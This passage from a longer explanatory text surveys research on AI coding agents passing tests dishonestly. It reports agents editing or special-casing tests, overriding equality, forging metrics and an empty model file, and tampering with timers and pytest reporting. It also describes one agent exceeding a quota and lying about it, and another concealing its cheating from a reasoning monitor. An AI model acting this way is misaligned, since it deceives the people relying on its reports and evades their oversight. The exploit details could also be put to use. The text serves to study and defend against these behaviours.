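Even a sensible mock can become inaccurate later. Hora and Robbes point out that a test with mocks is only as good as the match between the mocks and the real components, and that this match is hard to maintain as the code changes. If the shop's coupon service started sending expiry dates in a new format, a mock that still used the old format would let the tests pass while the checkout failed.

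### Tests that no honest program can pass

ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, uses tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. The share of tasks it passes is therefore its cheating rate, and the ideal score is 0%. Nobody has to read the agent's work to find out whether a pass was legitimate, as they would in an ordinary benchmark.

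The benchmark alters tests in two ways. In a one-off task, one expected value is wrong. For example, the specification implies that f(2) is 4, but the test requires 5. In a conflicting task, the correct assertion stays and a second one contradicts it, so the test requires f(2) to be both 4 and 5.

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the gold patch and on the unrepaired program, and dropped the task if either passed. That removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. For each kind of alteration, the final benchmark has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks.

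Agents could read and write the test files. They could submit up to ten times, and after each failed attempt they learned which tests had failed. They were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

Many agents cheated anyway. In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Within SWE-bench, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut can require understanding the code first.

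Some of the altered tests were faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study that reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. Some of these files no longer compiled. The original quality check could not detect this because a broken file fails on both the gold patch and the unrepaired program, just as a valid alteration should. An agent can rarely pass a broken test file by changing only the program, so these tasks probably lowered the rates of agents that left the tests alone and made test editing look more common among the cheats.

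### Four ways to pass an impossible test

Zhong and colleagues found four methods in the transcripts:

- **Editing the test.** Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion in a test for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and added a comment to justify the change.
- **Redefining equality.** Python lets a programmer decide what `==` means for a new type of object. One Django test required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the code in an object that counts as equal to any string.
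- **Keeping a hidden count.** Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its calls and return a different database name on the second one.
- **Special-casing.** GPT-4.1 checked for the exact attribute name that a test used and returned the answer that the test expected.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods, each in more than 14% of their cheats. On the one-off tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder again mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test inputs. Claude Opus 4 classified the cheats, so the exact shares depend on its classifications.

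The kind of contradiction in each set helps explain the difference between them. An agent can pass a test that wrongly expects f(2) to be 5 by adding one `if`. But if one test expects 4 and another expects 5 for the same input, no ordinary function can pass both. An agent that doesn't edit the tests then has to use a trick, such as counting calls in a hidden variable or returning an object that compares as equal to both numbers.

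Making the tests read-only helped most with models that mainly edited them, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

By autumn 2026, the differences between models had grown much larger. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told agents to follow the specification, said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file, but did not say whether the specification or the tests took priority. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its program passed the contradictory test after they restored the original tests.

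| Model | Cheated, out of 120 runs | Edited the test file | Clearly explained the conflict, among cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 of 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 of 83 |

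Only 27 of the 467 cheating runs involved an edited test file. In the rest, the agent changed its program to fit the bad test. Each task explicitly banned editing the test file and had a single wrong expected value in a very small program, which made special-casing easy. The result therefore doesn't show that newer models have become less likely to edit tests in general.

Cheating was much rarer in one set of tasks that had honest solutions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories that each contain a right thing to do, a shortcut that makes the work look finished and a hidden check. In some, the test and the code disagree, and the agent must work out which is wrong. Each of the 14 agent set-ups was run 12 times, and most never took the shortcut while claiming the job was done. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve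 runs per set-up are too few to measure a rare behaviour, but the gap between these results and those on impossible tasks is large. Cheating rates on impossible tasks measure what agents do when honest work cannot succeed, which is not the situation in most programming tasks.

### What agents do to tests in real projects

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent could not get one of them to pass and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user "Integration Tests Converted" and listed 16 converted tests in the test file.

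Zhang classed this as overselling, which means an agent making overconfident, misleading or false statements about its work. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. A language model applied these definitions and found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions.

Those figures include false claims about any kind of work and leave out milder overselling and test edits that the agent reported honestly, so they don't measure how often agents tamper with tests. Zhang also measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review of its work without permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. This large difference suggests that a rate from one group of users may not apply to another.

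A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before merging. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1,500 of 4,882 pull requests by agents modified existing tests. Editing tests is a normal part of an agent's work, so the useful comparison is with how people edit tests.

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, comparing those with and without agent involvement that were of similar size and from the same project. Pull requests with agent involvement were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add tests, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify existing tests and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete tests. When agents modified a test, they removed or rewrote an assertion about as often as people did (14.0% against 13.9%).

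Milanese and colleagues also looked for modified tests that had lost every assertion. They found this in 0.79% of the tests modified in agent-supported requests and 0.49% of those that people modified alone. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have been harmless, since a developer can move assertions into a helper function. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. They studied only merged requests, so their data exclude changes that reviewers rejected.

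The evidence on mocks is mixed. Hora and Robbes searched 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in how often new Java tests create mocks. The two studies covered different programming languages and used different methods. Hora and Robbes pooled commits from many projects, and Milanese and colleagues show that pooling can hide or even reverse a difference, because agents are more common in some projects than in others. Neither study shows how many mocks replaced something the test should have checked.

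New tests can also be too weak to catch anything. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that between 18% and 67% of agents' new test files had strong checks, depending on the agent. But people write weak tests too. In the Java projects, 10.6% of the tests that people added had no assertion of their own, compared with 6.4% of those in agent-supported requests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) also concludes that agents' assertions are not dramatically weaker than people's.

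### When the test really is out of date

When a program's requirements change, its tests have to change too. Daniel, Jagannath and colleagues pointed out in *ReAssert* (2009) that a developer can repair an outdated test or remove it, but removing it makes the suite less able to catch future mistakes.

ReAssert is a tool that suggests repairs to tests. Daniel, Dig and colleagues (2011), who built it, list examples such as replacing a fixed value, changing the type of assertion or splitting one assertion into several. An agent can use the same edits to hide a fault. ReAssert can't determine what the program ought to do, so the developer accepts or rejects each repair.

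Even deleting a failing test is often right. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, studied repair with current models. They write the task as

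TestRepair(T, V, V′) → T′

where V is the old program, V′ the new one and T a test that passes on V but fails on V′. The repaired test T′ must pass on V′ and keep the purpose of the original. The researchers collected 500 such cases from 15 Java projects.

Models did much better when they had more information. Given only the failure log, GPT-5.4 produced a passing test in 157 of the 500 cases. When it also had the changes to the code and some related, unchanged code, it produced one in 345. Because a model can get a pass by weakening the test, a person and a language model independently checked a random sample of repairs for this. They agreed on 375 of 382, and only 7 of those 375 had weakened the test.

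The researchers then gave 27 especially hard cases to the agent Codex. Codex could search both versions of the project but edit only the broken test's file. It repaired 12 correctly without extra help and 20 when the researchers supplied the failure log, the relevant code changes and the related code.

In one case, from the database project Apache IoTDB, a change to the program altered how other code must create two of its components, so the test's fixture no longer compiled. Without the extra information, Codex wrongly assumed that the program's results had changed and rewrote the assertions that checked them. When it had the information, it updated the fixture and left the assertions alone.

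Nothing suggests that Codex was trying to cheat in the first attempt. It had misdiagnosed the failure, and better information prevented the mistake. The same information would not stop an agent that was trying to pass the tests without fixing the code.

The study does not measure whether an agent can tell when a test needs editing. Developers had already changed the test in all 500 cases, so editing it was always the right answer. An agent facing an ordinary failure must make that judgment first.

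Agents can also miss tests that need updating. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode on several kinds of test maintenance. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, the agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. The agents work by responding to failures, and these tests don't produce any.

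### What makes an edit legitimate

A legitimate edit needs evidence about the requirement from somewhere other than the failing test, because every bad edit is also a response to a failing test. For the coupon, that evidence would be the printed terms or a decision by the shop. In the IoTDB case, it was the change to the two components, which explained the failure without any change in the expected results.

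Running the edited test on both the old and new versions of the program provides some evidence. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) counts an update as successful only if the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and the best agents achieved this in about 74% of tasks. This rule excludes an assertion like `is not None`, which passes on both versions. But a bad edit can still satisfy it. If the shop's code was once correct and a programmer introduced the strict comparison by mistake, a reversed assertion would fail on the old, correct version and pass on the new, faulty one.

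The edit should also be narrow. If a fixture no longer loads, the agent should repair the fixture and leave the assertions as they were. If one page has changed on purpose, the agent should update only that page's snapshot. A narrow edit can still be wrong, since changing one word can reverse the coupon's assertion. But a reviewer can check one changed line against the evidence for it much more easily than a whole rewritten test.

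Finally, the agent should report what it changed and why. In one of Ozer and Nti's runs, Qwen edited the forbidden test file and reported that it had "fixed a bug" there. The test did contain a mistake, so the description may have been accurate, but it left out which expected answer had changed and that the edit broke an instruction. Kimi usually did better, clearly explaining the conflict and asking the team to correct the test in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. Its program still broke the specification, but the user had the information needed to fix it.

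Even a correct edit can exceed the agent's authority. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the altered scikit-learn assertion in ImpossibleBench, it corrected a real error. Zhong and colleagues still counted the run as cheating, because they had told the agent not to modify the tests and to stop if it found a bad one. The agent should have proposed the correction and left the file alone. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's study came close to that standard. They never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 runs.

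## Changing the runtime, the harness or outside systems

GenProg's reported successes included 196 patches for 28 defects in PHP. When Qi and colleagues checked them, only 29 of the patches, covering five defects, gave the right output on the tests. The tests and their expected answers were unchanged, but the harness accepted the other 167 patches because it relied on the patched program to help test itself.

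### A judge that runs on the program it judges

GenProg was repairing the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in PHP. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, so the script needed an interpreter too. GenProg's harness ran the script on the interpreter with the candidate patch applied. A safe harness would have run the script on an unmodified copy and used the patched one only for the tests.

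The harness then made its decision in two lines of C:

```c
int res = system(buffer) >> 8;
if (res == 0) { /* accept patch */ }
```

The function `system` runs a command and returns a status number. The upper eight bits hold the program's exit code, and the lower bits record which signal killed the program, if one did. The operation `>> 8` discards the lower bits.

| What the test script does | Status number | After `>> 8` | Decision |
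|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes and reports success (exit code 0) | 0 | 0 | accept |
| Finishes and reports a failed test (exit code 1) | 256 | 1 | reject |
| Crashes with a segmentation fault (signal 11) | 11 | 0 | accept |

A segmentation fault is a forbidden memory access, and the operating system normally kills the program that causes one. The killed program never sets an exit code, so the eight bits that hold the code are zero, just as they are after a success. A patch could therefore break PHP badly enough to crash the test script, and the harness would record a repair.

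A bad patch could also pass without a crash if the patched interpreter ran the script incorrectly and the script ended with exit code 0 although a test had failed. Reading the whole status number would not have caught this. By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the maintainers of GenProg's benchmark had corrected the crash error, but the harness still ran the tests on the patched interpreter.

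Restoring the original files doesn't help here either. In the formula v = J(run(P, T, E)), the harness J is separate from the program P. But in the PHP case, part of J ran on P, so a fresh copy of the test script would have given the same wrong verdict.

### Sharing a process, a folder or a clock

The general fault is that a program shares a process, an interpreter or a file system with the code that grades it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, call this isolation failure. This failure is hard to avoid because a harness usually has to run code to test it. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, point out that most evaluation frameworks still trust results from an environment that the agent's code controls. Language models can now exploit the fault on purpose, in several ways.

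The simplest method is to exit early. Suppose `is_valid` ended the whole Python process with exit code 0 instead of returning an answer. The assertion on the next line would never run, and a harness that checks only the exit code would record a pass. In the libtiff case, the image tool was a separate program, so the script watching it kept running after the tool quit early. Here, the test stops too because it runs in the same process as the code.

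A solution can also replace the function that tests it. Some harnesses define their tests and then load the solution into the same Python session:

```python
def run_tests():
    assert is_valid(load_fixture("SPRING10"))

load(solution)      # the solution may define run_tests again
run_tests()
```

Python keeps the latest definition of a name. If the solution contains its own `run_tests` that does nothing, the last line calls that version and no assertion runs. The harness's source file is unchanged, so comparing it with the original would not reveal the override.

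An agent can also change the reported test results. Pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, automatically loads certain configuration files from the project. Wang and colleagues showed that a nine-line file of this kind could change every reported result in SWE-bench to a pass, even when the tests were correct and had failed. SWE-bench's clean container doesn't prevent this, because the harness restores the test files but leaves other files that the patch added.

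*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares an ordinary pytest harness with a stricter one. It covers three tricks that also appear in an Anthropic study of training: early exits, altered reporting and objects that count as equal to anything. The stricter harness loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function and compares the returned value with the expected one as text. An early exit counts as a failure because it returns no value. The file that alters reporting never loads because the harness doesn't use pytest, and comparing text bypasses the object's own definition of equality.

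A program being tested for speed may be able to tamper with the timer. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a GPU operation run faster. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to replace the timing functions with versions that recorded a tiny running time, which produced an implausibly high score even if the GPU code was no faster.

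METR detected reward hacking in only about 1% of o3's attempts across all tasks, so this task was unusually prone to it. Running times are harder to check afterwards than outputs, because a reviewer has to rerun the program with a clock the program can't access, rather than just compare a saved output with the right answer. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* also describes frontier models exploiting the evaluation software on GSO, a set of realistic code-optimisation tasks.

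Many benchmarks have faults like these. Wang and colleagues built an agent to attack ten popular ones, and it reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to devise attacks on tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and the benchmarks' graders accepted 230 of 429. As in Rajan's audit, the researchers had told the agents to attack, so these numbers reflect weaknesses in the harnesses rather than the agents' usual behaviour.

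### How often agents take shortcuts when honest work is possible

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured what agents do without such instructions. It tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on realistic tasks that can be solved honestly. The prompt contains nothing about cheating or monitoring.

The tasks fall into four families: preparing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps. An agent may get a single step or a chain in which later steps depend on earlier results. In the basic set-up, grading scripts and related data are stored near the agent's working files, as they are in many public benchmarks.

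Thaman logged every command and every file that the agents read or wrote, and used fixed rules to sort suspicious behaviour into six categories:

- **Leakage:** taking the answer from nearby data that is not part of the task.
- **Tampering:** changing the code or settings that measure the result.
- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping a required step and forging what it should have produced.
- **Proxy gaming:** satisfying a shallow check, such as one that looks only at a file's format.
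- **Special-casing:** writing code for the visible checks only.
- **Denial of evaluation:** crashing or stalling the grader to avoid a bad score.

In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report the model's performance. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script looked only for three numbers and a model file. It made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file as the model. The submission passed the visible checks, but Thaman's hidden grader recomputed the results and exposed the fabrication.

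Thaman also made a harder version of every step, with the same shortcuts but two to ten times as much data and tighter time and memory limits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls (commands and other actions) on the harder versions, up from 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
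|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The small increases for the two Claude 4.5 models could be due to chance, but the pattern across all 13 models probably isn't. A result of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on hard ones.

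These rates cover much more than interference with the harness. Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits, leakage 24% and tampering 19%. Tampering was most prominent in o3, which also had one of the highest rates on tasks that involved speeding up a program. In a typical example of reasoning about tampering, the agent considered adjusting the number of iterations to improve the reported speed-up because this was simpler than rewriting the algorithm.

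DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero differ greatly even though they share a base model. R1-Zero's later training was reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on example answers. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from reinforcement learning.

Exploit rates also rose with chain length. They were low for one or two steps, grew moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the tasks. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. That explanation is plausible, but it means that chain length and hidden checking changed together, so the benchmark doesn't show that long jobs alone make agents cheat more. Each model also attempted only five chains of each length.

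Thaman then tried four changes to the environment, one at a time and all together:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Unpredictable file names or markers in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to nearby files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Strict reading of outputs and protected grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

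The agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one log-tracing task, o3 had copied the answer from a leftover index file, but it solved the task honestly once that file was gone. Most of the improvement came from removing opportunities to cheat, and the agents did not become more honest in general. A new model might find a shortcut that the four changes leave open, or one that the logging rules don't detect.

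### Changes that outlast the run

Benchmarks usually throw the test environment away after each run. Developers often can't, because their tests use systems that other people depend on.

Suppose the shop's tests read coupons from a staging database, part of a shared copy of the live system where the team tries out changes. The agent can write to the database because the tests need write access. It moves SPRING10's expiry date to 1 April, and the test for 31 March passes. The repository, where the team keeps its code and tests, is unchanged, so a reviewer who looks at the agent's patch will find it empty.

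In the earlier example, the expiry date was in a fixture file, so restoring the original files exposed the change. Here the altered date is outside the repository, so restoring the files leaves it in place.

| Change | Repository restored | Repository restored, VIP20 added | Repository and database restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the comparison to `<=` | pass | pass | pass |
| Move SPRING10's date in the database | pass | fail | fail |
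| Move every coupon's date by a day | pass | pass | fail |

The test with VIP20 catches the single altered coupon, but not a change to all of them. Only restoring the database catches both, and this requires a copy made before the agent started.

A test run can therefore have two results, an output and a new state of the environment:

(output, E′) = run(P, T, E)

The next run starts from E′, and if E′ is in a shared database, that run may be someone else's. Suppose a colleague notices the faulty comparison and corrects it to `<=`. Because the date was altered, the corrected program accepts SPRING10 on 1 April, so the colleague's test, which checks that the shop refuses it that day, fails. The correct fix looks wrong because of a date change that doesn't appear in anyone's patch.

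The same can happen with caches, cloud settings and accounts. An old "coupon accepted" response in a cache can make a test pass without running `is_valid`. An agent might open a firewall so that a connection test succeeds, or give a test account staff rights so that the account can skip the expiry check. Both changes would remain after the task ended and could cause harm unrelated to coupons. Some effects, such as an email to customers or a payment to a supplier, cannot be undone.

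Software testers knew about a milder version of this problem long before coding agents existed. A test pollutes shared state if it changes that state and doesn't restore it. For example, a test of the shop's renewal page might extend SPRING10 by a week without changing it back. The last-day test would then pass on the broken program if it ran after the renewal test, but fail if it ran first. An agent that happened to run the renewal test first could report success without realizing that the program was still broken.

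Some existing tools address tests that leave shared state changed. PolDet, from 2015, compares a Java program's memory before and after each test and reports any lasting difference. iFixFlakies, from 2019, repairs tests whose results depend on the order in which they run, using code from existing tests that happen to reset the changed state. But comparing memory would not reveal an altered row in a remote database, and both tools look for accidents in tests that people wrote, not for an agent's deliberate changes.

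Pollution can also let one part of a submission fake the result of another. Houlamy and colleagues found this weakness in a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The harness tests the program in Python first, then tests the compiled C version in the same environment. The Python code can therefore replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer, and the submission would then pass even if its own C code prints nothing.

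An agent's changes can also take effect after it has stopped working. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on another Terminal-Bench task in which the agent replaces a tool for downloading files. The test set-up later uses that tool and installs a test runner that always reports success. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of demanding engineering work, guards against such leftovers. Its harness stops processes the agent left running, and it flags altered system packages and any score file that existed before grading.

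### Few documented cases outside the test environment

Few published cases describe an agent changing a live database, cloud setting or account to satisfy a check. The small number is weak evidence of how often this happens. Thaman's benchmark, for example, has no network access, so it cannot record such a change. A company that found one in its own systems might see no reason to publish it, or might assume it was an ordinary mistake.

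The closest well-described case was staged by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave an agent 100 computing credits for an urgent training job that needed more, and told it not to change the quota. According to OpenAI, the agent raised the quota to 500 credits and ran the job. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the agent falsely replied that it had stayed within the original limit. The job couldn't run under the original quota, so raising the quota resembles moving the coupon's date. But a quota limits computing use and doesn't test whether a program works, and Apollo had strongly pushed the agent to pursue its goal.

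Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in an internal security evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for material to help with their tasks, so the incident is not a clear example of changing an outside system to make a check pass.

Looking up an answer is different from changing the environment to pass a test. Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% without access to the project's later history and the open internet. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard tasks in a read-only environment with no answer to find. Nearly all the models searched for one anyway, although Claude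 Opus 4.8 hardly did. A copied fix can be correct, in which case it will still pass after the files and database are restored, and when tested with VIP20. The shop then gets a program that accepts its coupons on the last day, but the benchmark score is a misleading measure of the model's skill.

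## Why rewarding test passes favours these changes

For most bugs, there are far more ways to pass the tests than ways to fix the program. A developer who accepts any change that passes therefore relies on something other than the tests to guide the search towards a correct one. Reinforcement learning adds a second problem by making a model more likely to repeat whatever passed.

### Wrong patches that pass outnumber correct ones

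In the coupon example, there are 366 rules of the form "accept the coupon until k days after its expiry date", with k from 0 to 365. All of them pass the test for 31 March, but only k = 0 is correct. A second test that checks that the shop refuses the coupon on 1 April eliminates the other 365.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the correct and incorrect patches that two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, could try for 69 real bugs. Both tools can write new conditions as well as copy existing code. The bugs came from GenProg's main benchmark, excluding 36 "defects" that were really deliberate changes. For each bug, Long and Rinard generated the full set of possible patches in 16 versions of different sizes. For 45 bugs, no version contained a correct patch. For another 15, no version contained more than one.

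They then ran the tools for up to 12 hours on each of the 24 bugs that had a correct patch somewhere. These are the results for Prophet with its standard settings:

| Program | Bugs with a passing patch | Patches that passed | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 13 | 285 | 18 |
| All others | 9 | 2,564 | 7 |

For PHP, about one in 16 patches that passed the tests was correct, compared with one in 366 for the other programs. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program had. For three PHP bugs, every wrong patch the tools tried failed the tests.

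When Prophet was allowed to edit more statements in more ways, the number of bugs with a correct patch in its search space rose from 19 to 24, but the number for which its first passing patch was correct fell from 15 to 6. For 11 of the other 18 bugs, a wrong patch passed first, and for the remaining 7, Prophet ran out of time.

A coding agent can make any edit Prophet can, and it can also change the tests, the environment and sometimes the harness. If it picked its changes at random, it would almost never find a correct one.

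### A searcher that understands the code

How often a passing patch is correct depends on the searcher's preferences as well as on the number of patches:

odds that a passing patch is correct = (N_c / N_w) × (w_c / w_w)

Here N_c and N_w are the numbers of correct and wrong patches that pass, and w_c and w_w are the average chances that the searcher proposes a given correct patch and a given wrong patch. In the second row of the table, N_c is 7 and N_w is 2,557, so for a searcher with no preference, the odds that a passing patch is correct are 1 to 365. If the searcher were 1,000 times as likely to propose each correct patch as each wrong one, the odds would be 7,000 to 2,557, and 73% of its passing patches would be correct.

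Even Prophet was trained on programmers' past fixes to identify which kinds of change tend to be correct, and it tried those first. Its first patch was correct for 15 bugs, compared with 11 for SPR, which used hand-written rules instead. A language model is trained on vastly more code and can also use the bug report, so it is much better at predicting what a correct patch looks like.

The same understanding also helps the model find wrong patches that pass. GenProg could delete a check by luck, but it could not read a test and write a branch for the test's input. The ratio w_c / w_w therefore depends on the model's inclinations as well as its understanding, and training on test results can change those inclinations. The counting argument shows how much depends on them, but it doesn't predict how often an agent will cheat.

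### How reinforcement learning amplifies a shortcut

Suppose a model has only two strategies. It can work honestly, which passes the tests with probability p, or take a shortcut, which passes with probability q. It chooses the shortcut with probability π_s and honest work with probability π_h = 1 − π_s. A softmax policy turns a score for each strategy into these probabilities:

π_s = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

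where a is the shortcut's score and b is the score for honest work. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is π_h·p + π_s·q.

Training changes both scores in whichever direction raises the average reward, in proportion to the slope. The slope for a is π_s·π_h·(q − p), and the slope for b is the same with a minus sign. The log-odds of the shortcut, ln(π_s/π_h), equal a − b, so they change at the rate

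2·π_s·π_h·(q − p)

Training makes the shortcut more likely whenever q is greater than p. On a hard task with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, if the model starts by taking the shortcut 1% of the time, the log-odds of the shortcut initially rise at a rate of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.016. That is slow, since the log-odds start at −4.6 and must reach 0 before the model takes the shortcut half the time. But the rate increases with π_s. The table counts updates at a learning rate of 1.

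| Share of attempts that use the shortcut | Updates needed | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 11% |
| 2% | 32 | 12% |
| 10% | 59 | 18% |
| 50% | 68 | 50% |
| 90% | 76 | 82% |
| 99% | 135 | 89% |

The share takes 59 updates to reach 10%, then only 17 more to reach 90%. The pass rate rises from 11% to 89%, although p stays at 0.1 and the model gets no better at the honest work. A developer watching only the pass rate would think the model had suddenly become better at programming.

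In real training, models have many strategies, their honest skill usually improves, and what they learn on one task affects others. But one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes close to the two-strategy case. A small model, Qwen3-4B, earns the full reward if its code passes the real tests or if a test function that it wrote itself runs without an error. Because the reward is the same either way, the route that succeeds more often has the advantage.

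### Hard tasks and untried shortcuts

On easy tasks, training reduces the shortcut's share because honest work passes more often. For example, if honest work passes 95% of the time (p) and the shortcut passes 90% (q), then q − p is negative. On an impossible task, honest work never passes, so p is zero and only shortcuts earn rewards.

Harder tasks also need a better reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches a fraction c of the shortcuts and withholds their reward. The shortcut still spreads if q·(1 − c) is greater than p. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the reviewer has to catch about 89% of shortcuts to stop them spreading. If p were 0.6, catching a little over a third would be enough.

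Some training methods give extra weight to rare successes. GRPO, a common one, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by its difference from the group's average result, usually divided by the standard deviation. If four of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt scores +1. If only one passes, it scores about +2.6, and on an impossible task that pass has to be a shortcut.

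Developers also look for hard tasks, because a model learns little from tasks it always passes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba, describes estimating each training task's pass rate and dropping tasks that were too easy, along with noisy failures. But a hard task that the model sometimes solves can have the same pass rate as an impossible one on which it sometimes cheats.

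Difficulty seems to matter after training too. Thaman found that even models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, and suggests that their later training suppresses cheating only while they can still find honest solutions. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* reports that four models given an impossible sorting task often tampered with the evaluation, even when told not to.

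A shortcut that the model never tries earns no reward, so training can't reinforce it. In the formula, the rate is zero when π_s is zero. A model that starts by taking the shortcut in 1% of attempts needs 68 updates to reach 50%, while one that starts at 0.1% needs about 630. If the shortcut is rare enough, it may never come up in training. A run of 50,000 attempts has only about a 5% chance of including a shortcut that the model takes once in a million attempts.

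### Training runs in which agents learned shortcuts

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in the environments OpenAI used to train a reasoning model on coding tasks. One let the agent end the program before all the tests had run, and the other let it skip tests. During training, the agent learned to use both faults on many tasks.

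The agent often wrote down its plan first, so a second model that read its reasoning could detect the cheating. Baker and colleagues then tried lowering the reward whenever this monitor objected. Under strong training pressure, the agent went on cheating but stopped revealing its intention. A possible explanation, based on the two-strategy model, is that the penalty lowers q only for shortcuts the agent announces, so training favours those it doesn't announce. Even without such a penalty, agents don't always write down their plans. Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72% of cheating episodes.

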